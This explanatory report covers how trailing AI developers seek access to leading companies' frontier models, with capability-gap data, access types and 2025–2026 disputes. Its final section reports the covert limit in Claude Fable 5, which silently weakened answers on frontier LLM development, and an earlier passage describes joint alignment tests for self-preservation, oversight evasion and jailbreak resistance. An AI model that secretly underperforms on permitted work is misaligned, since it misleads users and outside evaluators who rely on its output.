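# Pressure from trailing AI developers for access to frontier models, and how leaders respond

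## Leading and trailing developers, and the kinds of access at stake

A handful of companies build general-purpose AI models. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text and other data, and they can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most of these companies sell access to their models over the internet, and a competitor can often buy it like any other customer. The competitor has good reason to do so when the seller's model is better than its own, especially if that model can help build the next one. It may also want things the public product doesn't include, such as a version without restrictions, an unreleased model, the methods used to build a model, or the model itself. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about how much of this a leading company should share.

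The leading developer, or leader, is the company with the most capable model at a given time, whether that model is released or internal. An internal model is one that a developer's own staff use but the public can't buy. A trailing developer also builds general-purpose models, but its best one is less capable than the leader's. The capability gap is the difference in capability between those two models.

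### Who leads, and for how long

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, publishes an Intelligence Index that rolls nine evaluations into one score, with equal weight on knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points. A day later Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59, as PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported. In November Anthropic went back in front with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Adding the scores in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives this order:

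| Developer | Best model with a score | Index score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | – |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 8 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 50 | 15 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 33 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 33 |

OpenAI's place in the table may already be out of date, because the table has no score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists as released on 17 November.

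The lead on the index had also changed several times earlier in the year. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was narrowly first in January (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took first place in early February (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). About two weeks later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took the lead by four points (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

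The research organisation Epoch AI provides a longer record, measuring how many days each model spent at the top of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen models led after it, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counted any increase in the top score as a change of leader, however small, so some of these leads would be longer under a stricter rule.

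These leads are also counted by model, so one can end when a company overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, which kept OpenAI in front for 194 days in a row. Seven weeks is therefore a poor guide to how long a rival has to wait to take the lead.

Who leads also depends on the measure. The website Arena ranks models by blind user votes, which measure preference more than ability. In its ranking for 23–29 November, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the first three places overall and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth, but first for front-end coding. Within the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on one test of work in a computer terminal when version 5 came out. "Trailing" therefore describes a company's overall position, and a trailing company can still lead on particular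 tasks.

### Measuring the gap in points and in months

One way to measure a capability gap is to subtract the rival model's index score from the leader's on the same day. The difference in points shows how much better the leader's model is. The other way is to count the months since the leader had the rival's current score, which shows how long the rival would need to catch up if it improved at the leader's past pace.

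Epoch AI has measured both the score gap and the time lag for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model available with the best model of any kind. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in Epoch's earlier study of 2023 to October 2025.

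The four-month estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recomputed them many times on resampled benchmark results. It used a lenient test, treating an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those runs. When Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. A cruder calculation gives a similar figure. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

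Point scores are comparable only within one version of one index. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when it launched on 9 June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 60 a week later on version 4.1 of the index. The change from version 4.3 to version 5 had a larger effect, moving the best open-weight developer from 3 points behind the leader to 12, while the best model with weights already published was 26 points behind. Most of that jump probably reflects the change in tests, since 60% of version 5 rests on private questions or held-out answers, and Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues more generally that a single "distance" hides which abilities the tests cover, and that the field changes what it tests every 12 to 18 months.

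The open-weight lag is only one of several gaps. Google and OpenAI, which keep their flagship weights closed, trail Anthropic in the table too, but by much less than DeepSeek does.

### Why the public gap can be too small

Indexes score only the models that testers can access. Epoch says its own estimate may be too low partly because the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, for example, so outsiders could not evaluate it independently, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out. They could evaluate Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with added safeguards (refusals, classifiers that flag risky requests, and rerouting to another model). But on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, these safeguards rerouted the work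 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's score partly reflects the older model's performance.

Time matters here too. The release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release. Suppose the leader's public models are G months ahead of a rival's, the leader's release lag is L months, and the rival's is R months. If both companies advance at the same steady pace, the gap between their internal models is

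G + L − R.

For example, if the public gap is two months, and the leader waits four months before release (L) while the rival waits one (R), the real gap is five months. The public figure is too small when the leader holds its models back longer than the rival does, and too large when the rival holds back longer. Neither index measures L or R.

### What a rival could be given

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide any decision about access into three choices: which part of the model to share, what the recipient may do with it, and who the recipient is. Possible uses include sampling (sending prompts and reading the answers), inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying. Seven kinds of access are worth distinguishing when the recipient is a competing developer.

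**Ordinary paid use.** The rival pays by volume, like any other customer. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. The rival's engineers can use the model to write code, look for bugs or analyse experiments. The leader is paid for the computing capacity it gives up, but it also lets a competitor study how the model behaves. The leader can end this access at any time by closing the account. Hosted access can also stop for every customer at once. A week after Fable 5's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first and noted that it was "currently unavailable". Customers keep any code they have already written with a model.

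**Use without safeguards** gives the rival the same model with fewer refusals. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 this way, at the same price as Fable 5.2 and with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. The rival gains most in the fields that the safeguards block, though safeguards also block some harmless work. The leader loses part of its protection against misuse and has to trust the recipient's own controls. It can switch off access, but it can't take back results the recipient already has, such as a list of security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved security customers may use, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

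**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on the rival's own data, for example to improve it in a language it handles badly. The leader can offer this as a service and keep the weights on its own servers. The rival then has a version that suits its work, perhaps including its research, better than the public one does. The leader gives up some control over the model's behaviour, because further training can weaken the safeguards. But it can delete the altered copy, which stays on its servers, so Kembery and colleagues recommend fine-tuning services as a reversible alternative to publishing weights.

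**Use of an internal model before release.** The rival gains time, up to the whole release lag. If the model speeds up research, those months may be worth more than the same months of access after launch, when every competitor has the model. The leader loses the head start it may have held the model back to keep, and a competitor sees an unannounced product. Some companies already give selected outsiders early access on a small scale. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch, and Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders about two weeks before the date that TecAdmin gives for its general release. The leader can withdraw this access as easily as ordinary use, but it cannot recover the lost lead time.

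**Outputs as training data.** Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. The rival sends many prompts x to the leader's model, stores the answers y, and adjusts its own model to make those answers more probable. In the simplest form, it minimises the average of −log p(y | x), where p is the probability that its own model gives to the answer. The rival gets examples of good work without having to pay experts to write them or work out how to produce them itself, and the leader may be helping to train a model that will replace its own. If the leader closes the account, the rival gets no new answers but keeps the stored ones and the model it trained on them. Anyone with ordinary paid access can collect outputs, which is why leaders and rivals quarrel about distillation so much.

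**Research know-how** covers training recipes, data, the results of failed experiments, and the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Lambert reports that the few leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and that the companies close behind, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. A rival with this know-how can build better models itself and no longer depends on the leader's service. The leader can't take the know-how back, because the rival's researchers will still have it even if a contract forbids them to use it.

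**The weights themselves.** With the weights and enough chips, a rival can run as many copies of the model as it likes, inspect it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The leader loses its income from that use and can no longer see what the model is doing. Kembery and colleagues stress that downloadable models can spread worldwide and can't be retracted. A private transfer to one company is narrower than open publication because the contract can require secrecy and deletion, but the leader then relies on the recipient's honesty and its security against theft.

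### The clause against building competing models

Because ordinary use already gives customers a model's outputs, developers try to restrict competing uses by contract. The usual term bars customers from using the service or its outputs to build a competing model, though the wording varies. In terms published in 2025, OpenAI barred customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its own. Anthropic barred customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing models.

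Both wordings plainly cover distillation, but it is less clear whether they forbid a rival's programmer from asking the model to repair training software. A broad reading forbids this because the repaired code is an output that helps develop a competing model, while a narrow reading covers only outputs that go into the training data. The difference matters a lot to a trailing developer, since the broad reading rules out the research help that makes a better model worth having and the narrow one allows most of it. "Competing" is also vague. A company can build both a small spam filter and a general-purpose assistant, and only the assistant obviously threatens the seller.

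The clause is a promise by the customer, so the leader has to find out that someone has broken it before it can close an account or sue. Breaches are harder to detect when other firms resell the model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 directly and through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Google is one of Anthropic's closest competitors. The leader can also waive the clause for a particular customer, so a rival that wants to use a better model openly to help build its own models can ask for written permission.

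## Why a capability gap produces demands for access

AI models now do part of the work of AI research, so the company with the best model can also build its next one faster. Trailing developers press for access mainly because they lack this speed advantage, although they also want better models for their products, security and safety research.

### How a lead compounds

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is good at research engineering. Its staff have the model write training code, run experiments and look for bugs, so they finish the next model earlier than they otherwise would. That model takes over more of the work, and the one after it comes sooner still. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that each round leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build its successor. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the usual name for this loop.)

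*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of the loop. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Let C be the capability of the models developers train, and Ȧ the speed at which A improves. Better algorithms raise C, and more capable models then raise Ȧ by finding further improvements.

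An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With a fixed research staff and a fixed supply of chips, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The product is the additional effect through AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% gain in A raises Ȧ by 0.4% directly and raises capability, C, by 0.5%, and that a 1% gain in C raises Ȧ by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so growth would gradually slow unless the company added people or chips.

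A leader doesn't have to pass that threshold to pull ahead. Even at 0.8, researchers with the better model make faster progress than they would without it. The advantage shrinks if something else limits the research. Cunningham and colleagues list human judgement, chips for experiments, chips for running the AI, and data as possible bottlenecks. A rival short of chips would therefore get less out of the same model than the leader does.

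Compounding also means that the same lag in months can become a larger capability gap. If the leader improves by 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of recent progress on its index, a rival six months behind trails by 7 points. If AI help then doubles the leader's pace and the rival still repeats each of the leader's steps six months later, the gap grows to 14 points.

That is a generous assumption, because the rival can only repeat the leader's steps on schedule if it gets similar help. If it continues at 14 points a year while the leader moves at 28, it will be 21 points behind after a year, and its lag will have grown from six months to nine. One way to avoid this is to use the leader's model in its own research, but whether the rival could then catch up also depends on its chips and staff.

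### What a delay of three or six months could cost

Nardo (2026), in the LessWrong post *Model access for third-parties*, estimated the disadvantage of waiting for access. The figures come from the forecasting model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will reach certain milestones and how fast it will progress afterward. "Uplift" here is the factor by which AI speeds up software research and development. The last two columns show the leader's uplift divided by that of a developer using older models.

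| Date and milestone | Uplift with the newest model | With models 3 months old | With models 6 months old | Leader's advantage at 3 months | Leader's advantage at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, Automated Coder | 2.8x | 2x? | 1.5x? | 1.4x | 1.9x |
| February 2029, TED-AI | 84x | 9x | 3.3x | 9x | 25x |
| May 2029, ASI | 1,700x | 84x | 9x | 20x | 189x |

An Automated Coder can take over all of a developer's programming. TED-AI at least matches top human experts at almost all mental work, and ASI (superintelligence) is far better than the best humans at it. Nardo put the question marks in the first row.

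In the February 2029 row, the leader does 84 months' worth of ordinary software research in one month. A developer with three-month-old models does nine months' worth, and one with six-month-old models a little over three. The same delay is a far greater disadvantage in the later rows. If uplift tripled every quarter, the leader would always work three times as fast as a developer three months behind. In these forecasts, uplift goes from 3.3x in August 2028 to 9x in November, 84x in February and 1,700x in May, so the quarterly multiple rises from about 3 to 9 to 20.

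These figures come from a model and depend heavily on a few assumptions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, uses its own simpler forecasting model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model for its sensitivity to one parameter, which controls whether the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing this parameter can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The growing effect of a fixed delay also depends on faster-than-exponential growth, so the table is a poor guide to dates or exact ratios.

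Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap, because the post is about safety researchers, auditors and similar outsiders, and much of their work benefits less from AI than software research does. That reason doesn't apply well to a competing developer, whose staff do software research.

A rival may also gain less than the table suggests because it has its own models, which Nardo mentions when setting trailing developers aside. In February 2029, a rival whose own model matched the leader's from three months earlier would gain a factor of nine from full access, while one whose best option was six months old would gain a factor of 25. The companies furthest behind therefore have the most reason to ask for access, at least if they have the chips to use it.

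Nardo guessed that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Anthropic's record in 2026 fits that range. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, chief executive Dario Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that another internal model finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November.

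### How much AI speeds up AI research today

Measured uplift in 2026 is closer to the table's first row than to its second, and estimates rose during the autumn. Almost all the detailed evidence is about Anthropic.

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the company's pace of progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR saw a private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

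In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of it AI handled. By August Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

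The rise is steep, but the index doesn't measure the speed of AI development. If people still do the slowest steps, AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and barely change when the next model is ready. Anthropic also used its own model for the grading.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the speed effect in the same month. They calculated that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. From gains reported by AI engineers, they roughly estimated that the increase had been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared, and was growing. Compounded over Epoch AI's average open-weight gap of 8 points, even 9% a point would make a leader's research about twice as productive as a trailing developer's, and 15% would make it about three times as productive. These figures are rough, because engineers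 may misjudge their own gains.

The fullest evidence so far came out on 5 November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its overall estimate was also about a twofold speed-up (plausible range 1.3 to 3), and it attributed about 80% of that to AI help, as Rodriguez reports. Anthropic's staff already used Claude during the earlier period, so the speed-up over working without AI is probably larger.

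Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the doubling threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the stock-market filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says it does not think that model has met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. The August view of no sustained doubling therefore no longer describes where Anthropic expects to be, but it is still unclear whether current models already double the pace.

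Claims about individual researchers are much higher. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from an eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

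A twelvefold gain in personal productivity and a twofold gain in overall pace can both be roughly right if waiting for experiments, chips or decisions slows the rest of the work. People may also exaggerate how much a tool helps them. Still, by these reports, a rival limited to something like Mythos 5 would get about half the benefit that Anthropic's staff get from their newest model. The June 2028 row of the table has a similar ratio for models six months old.

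Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts partly as a way to avoid giving others "a roadmap". So Anthropic thinks rivals could speed up if they knew what was driving its progress, even without access to the model.

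Rivals may also find it hard to tell how much they are missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. Adding the internal models' scores makes the case for a continuing acceleration much clearer.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported. A three-month wait would remove much of the leader's head start if the model went on sale during that time, but a two-week wait makes little difference to a rival when the model stays internal for months.

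### Products, security and safety research

Some trailing developers need a competitor's model because their customers ask for it. For example, a company that makes a coding tool may train its own models but still lose customers if the tool doesn't offer the best model available. The supplier may be competing for the same customers, and some leaders have cut off competitors' access since 2025. Not every product needs the best model, though. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that businesses facing rising costs moved some tasks to cheap open-weight models from China.

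Security gives rivals a more urgent reason to ask for access. Every developer has to protect its weights, code and customers' data, and a leader's model may find flaws that the developer's own model misses. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems while it delayed its next model, according to The Straits Times. Other developers probably have many issues too, and would want to fix them before attackers get an equally capable model. Access after the public launch may be too late, and a version that refuses security work may not help.

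Approved customers can get fewer restrictions on security work, but a commenter on Nardo's post could not recall a similar programme for AI research. Claude Fable 5 had classifiers that restricted its use for AI research, and another commenter said that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, had no access to a version without these classifiers. A rival that buys the public model may therefore not get some of the research help it wanted.

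Trailing developers also employ safety researchers, who could use a stronger model to test and monitor their own company's systems. A commenter on the same post argued that most good safety work will happen outside the leading company when it matters most, because any given company probably won't be the leader then. If so, keeping the best model inside one company would slow down most of the people doing this work.

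A leader that gave a rival access for safety research would have trouble telling what the rival did with it, because the same model can help with training methods an hour later. Anthropic's 14-day rule raises a similar problem. It exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what qualifies.

### When the best models become too valuable to sell

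Everyone making these demands assumes that the leader sells access to its models, or at least might. In July 2026, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued that leading developers may stop offering their best models. According to the article, when one or two developers are far ahead, their best business is selling the model itself at a high markup, but once five to seven companies have similar models, prices fall and the profit goes to whoever builds the best products or owns the computing capacity.

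A developer with a narrow lead can keep its best model to itself and build products that competitors can't match with older technology, but if it sells access, competitors can use the model to build equally good products. Big Technology sees signs of a move towards products in Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Design, and in OpenAI's plan to combine ChatGPT with its coding tool, Codex.

The compounding loop gives trailing developers another reason to demand access. Chips used to serve customers can't run the developer's research at the same time. The more a model speeds up research, the more those chips are worth to the developer, and the more customers have to pay to use them. Nardo expects the market price of frontier models to rise partly for this reason. A rival might then be allowed to use a model but unable to afford as much use as the leader's own staff get.

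In an interview quoted by Big Technology, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected withholding the best models. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, calling concentrated power over AI "terrifying". His statement is evidence of intent, but it doesn't bind OpenAI if its incentives change.

Lost revenue is a better reason to doubt the prediction. Withholding the best models would probably cost developers much of their income from metered access, as Big Technology concedes, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A commenter on Nardo's post asked how these companies could keep growing without selling better models. Nardo replied that wider use of existing models, private demonstrations to investors, government money or new lines of business might be enough, but put the chance that the mid-2026 generation would be the last on general sale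 at only about 10%.

So far the sceptics have been right. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all sold newer models since July, and Anthropic continued to do so after its shares began trading on 19 November. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has also paused the general release of some newer models until its classifiers against misuse improve. The reason for the pause is safety rather than commercial advantage, but it still delays rivals' access.

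Another commenter suggested a compromise that avoids most of the revenue problem. A developer could keep its largest model internal and sell smaller, cheaper ones trained on its outputs. Customers would still get something better every few months, and the developer would have sales to show its investors. But a trailing developer that bought every release would never get to use the model the leader's own researchers use.

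## How leading developers have treated rivals' access since 2025

The public disputes over rivals' access since 2025 have been about models already on sale, with Anthropic and OpenAI as the suppliers. They have cut off a competitor's paid access, or announced that they would, and Anthropic has weakened a model for certain kinds of AI research. The two companies have also switched off some safeguards so that each could run safety tests on the other's models.

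### Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In early 2025 it offered customers models from several developers and recommended Anthropic's Claude. It bought most of its Claude capacity directly from Anthropic and included Claude in its subscriptions.

At the start of June 2025, Anthropic told Windsurf, with less than a week's notice, that it was withdrawing nearly all of the capacity it supplied for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A few days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that these reports were the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said at a conference. He also said Anthropic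 was short of computing capacity and wanted to save what it had for lasting partnerships.

Windsurf replied in a notice that now appears as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). It said it had always been willing to pay, and that Anthropic's conduct would harm many companies besides Windsurf. Other suppliers could provide some Claude capacity, but not enough at short notice. Windsurf therefore removed direct access to Claude for free and trial users, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

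Windsurf's customers could still use Claude by "bringing their own key", which meant opening an account with Anthropic, paying Anthropic for their usage, and entering the account's access code in Windsurf. Anthropic was therefore still willing to serve the same programmers in the same editor, as long as it sold to them directly. This was less convenient for the programmers, and Windsurf lost the sale.

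OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's founders and license its technology, and Cognition, maker of the coding agent Devin, bought the rest. By 16 July, about six weeks after the cut-off, all paying Windsurf users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Access returned within days of the change of buyer, which fits Kaplan's main reason for the cut-off better than it fits an increase in Anthropic's computing capacity. Anthropic may also have gained capacity, since Kaplan had mentioned new infrastructure from Amazon.

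Akshat Agarwal, Windsurf's vice-president of product, told TechTalks that usage had not dropped significantly, although users' most common request was to get Claude back (*Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact*, 2025). Cognition also highlighted Claude when it announced that it was buying Windsurf. First in its list of what it was acquiring was the editor, "now with *full* access to the latest Claude models".

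Windsurf had announced no plans to train its own models, according to TechTalks, so Anthropic was acting against OpenAI, Windsurf's expected owner. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep Claude's outputs from OpenAI. A coding tool passes users' requests to the model and returns the answers, so the tool's owner may be able to collect both.

### Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2025

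OpenAI was also a direct customer of Anthropic. Its staff used Claude through the API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Anthropic revoked this access on 1 August 2025, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5.

Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch. He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI said it had used the API for benchmarking and safety work, as other companies in the industry do.

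Both accounts could be true. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing and responses to dangerous or illegal requests, including requests about self-harm and child sexual abuse material. A developer can use such tests to find where its model is behind, and a coding tool to help improve it.

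Nulty publicly complained about the coding tools, and he did not accuse OpenAI of training GPT-5 on Claude's answers. Anthropic was therefore interpreting its ban on building competing products broadly enough to cover a rival's engineers using Claude at work. It remains unclear how much they used it and whether any code that Claude wrote went into GPT-5.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, called the decision disappointing but said OpenAI respected it. She added that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. OpenAI probably lost little by leaving that access open, because Claude Code was then the leading coding tool and Anthropic's engineers already had it.

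Anthropic said it would keep providing API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not say whether OpenAI would qualify.

### Testing each other's models

During these disputes, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested the safety of each other's models. They agreed to do so in early summer 2025, each using its own tests, and both published their results on 27 August, less than four weeks after OpenAI lost its general access to Claude.

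Anthropic and OpenAI each let the other test its public models with some safeguards switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the disabled safeguards as external to the model. External safeguards, such as classifiers, run as separate software, whereas a model learns its refusals in training. Switching off the external safeguards lets a tester see how the model itself behaves.

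Anthropic's team looked for several kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattering users, helping them do harm, and acting to preserve itself. It also tested whether a model could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety and misalignment evaluations on Claude. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.)

Both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were good at resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4. VentureBeat reported that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

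The arrangement gave neither company much of a competitive advantage. The models were already public, so neither company saw an unreleased product. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was substantially better on some of the behaviours tested. The access was also reciprocal, so each company could expect the other to treat it fairly.

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wanted more tests of this kind. He told TechCrunch that such collaboration mattered more now that millions of people use AI every day, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. He also asked how the industry could set a common safety standard while companies were spending billions and competing over staff, users and products.

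### The limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried a different restriction, leaving rivals' accounts open but making its new model less useful for building other frontier models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. One paragraph described a limit on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". An LLM, or large language model, is the type of model that Claude and its main competitors are based on. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reprints the passage. Anthropic's examples were:

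- software for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text
- systems that spread a training run across many chips
- the design of chips for machine learning

When Fable 5's other safeguards rerouted a request, such as one that looked like hacking or distillation, the user saw a notice. Requests about frontier AI development still went to Fable 5, but the system made the answers less effective without telling the user.

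Anthropic gave three examples of how it could do this. It could change the prompt before the model received it. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights.

Anthropic said it had added the limit because recent models could speed up their own development. It wrote that using safeguards to enforce its ban on building competing models "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

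The examples also show how broadly Anthropic understood that ban. Anthropic had a separate safeguard against distillation, so the new one was aimed at help with research and engineering. The new safeguard also depended on what a request was about, so a university group or a nonprofit building an open model could trigger it just as a large competitor could.

### How many people the limit affected

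Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and expected that traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of the organisations using the model.

The first figure makes the limit look negligible, but the second suggests that a few organisations would meet it often. Suppose all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these organisations sent an average amount of traffic, so that they accounted for 0.1% of the total. The share of their requests affected would be

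0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%.

If they used Fable 5 ten times as heavily as the average customer, the share would be 3%. Anthropic didn't publish the numbers needed to calculate the real share. A team that trains large models might have hit the limit every day, even though most customers probably never would have.

### The objections

Researchers and developers began to object within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) collected many of their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

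Much of the anger was about secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds and studies open models, called it "appalling" to be cut off in an underhand way from using a cutting-edge model for his work. He said it made Anthropic look "anti-science", and therefore opposed to progress and safety.

A user can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. An engineer who gets poor code may spend days looking for the fault, or start an expensive training run with it. Publishing the policy in the system card doesn't solve this, because the engineer still doesn't know which answers to distrust. Weakening answers also makes the model harder to test, because an outside group measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research could end up measuring the effect of the safeguard rather than the model's full ability.

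Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser now at the Foundation for American Innovation, was more worried about the credibility of AI safety. He called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it gave much more weight to the claim that safety talk is hype meant to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic may have been sincere about the danger, but the safeguard also protected it from competitors, and outsiders could not easily tell which motive mattered more.

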